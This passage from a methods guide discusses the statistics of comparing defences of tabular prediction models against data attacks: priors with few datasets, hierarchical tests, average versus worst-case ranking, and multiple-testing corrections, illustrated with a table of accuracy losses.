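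The prior matters more when there are few datasets. In *Time for a change*, moving the imaginary dataset from zero to an extreme loss or win changed the reported probabilities by less than four percentage points. With only six tables, moving the half table from zero to a large win raises the probability from 74% to 86%. A researcher with three to ten datasets should report the result under several priors.

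A Bayesian analysis doesn't automatically protect against picking the best of many results either. With a flat prior, the posterior is centred on the observed lead, so the best of five useless defences looks as good as it did before. A hierarchical model can reduce this problem by estimating all the datasets together, treating each dataset's true difference as a draw from a common distribution. It also allows for some datasets giving noisier results than others, which the ordinary Wilcoxon test doesn't do because it uses only the average for each dataset. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) finds its hierarchical test more cautious than the Wilcoxon test, which readily detects trivial differences when there are many datasets. The hierarchical test also has lower power, so it misses real differences more often, and with a handful of datasets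 it may leave nearly every comparison undecided.

### Ranking defences by the average attack or the worst one

After testing several defences against several attacks, a researcher has to decide how to rank them. The average loss across attacks and the loss under the worst attack can give opposite orders. The results of Biloš and colleagues for three undefended models show how. The table gives the accuracy each model lost, in percentage points, under three of the eight attacks, followed by summaries of all eight:

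| | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipping the labels of central rows | 3.7 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Replacing values with their ranks in the column | 8.0 | 10.1 | 0.4 |
| Rescaling the main directions of variation | 8.3 | 5.0 | 8.9 |
| Average of all eight attacks | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Worst of the eight attacks | 8.3 | 10.1 | 8.9 |

Mitra is the most robust on average and TabPFNv2 the least, but TabPFNv2 has the smallest worst-case loss. TabICLv2 comes last in the worst case because of one attack, which replaces values with ranks. Without that attack, it would come first on both measures.

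The average depends on which attacks the researcher includes. Adding several weak attacks lowers every average and can hide a serious failure. An attacker who knows the defence will choose whichever attack works best, so the worst case is the better guide to security. The average is better for accidental corruption, or for attackers who can't find out which defence is in use, provided the mix of attacks is realistic.

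Worst-case figures are also noisier. The intervals for the three worst losses run from 3.6 to 13.7 points for TabPFNv2, 3.4 to 18.7 for TabICLv2 and 4.0 to 14.7 for Mitra, and they overlap too much to rank the three by worst-case loss. The largest of several noisy losses tends to overstate the true maximum. If a defence's true loss is 5 points under each of four attacks, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.66, the largest observed loss averages 5.7 points. Choosing the worst attack with one set of seeds and measuring its damage with another removes this bias, but understates the worst-case loss if the first set picks the wrong attack.

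The worst attack can also differ from one dataset to another. Suppose one attack lowers trimmed mean's score by 10 points on the first dataset and has no effect on the second, and another attack does the reverse. Each attack lowers the score by 5 points on average, but an attacker who can see the dataset will pick the more damaging attack and lower the score by 10 points both times. To measure the defence against such an attacker, the researcher should find the worst attack on each dataset before averaging over datasets.

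The correction for multiple tests also depends on the claim. To claim that a defence beats the baseline under at least one of four attacks, the researcher needs Holm's procedure, because any of the four tests could be significant by chance. To claim that it wins under every attack, the researcher needs all four tests to be significant but can use the ordinary 0.05 threshold for each, because one false positive is not enough to establish the claim. This stronger claim needs more trials, because if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a defence that beats the baseline under all four attacks will pass all four tests only 41% of the time.
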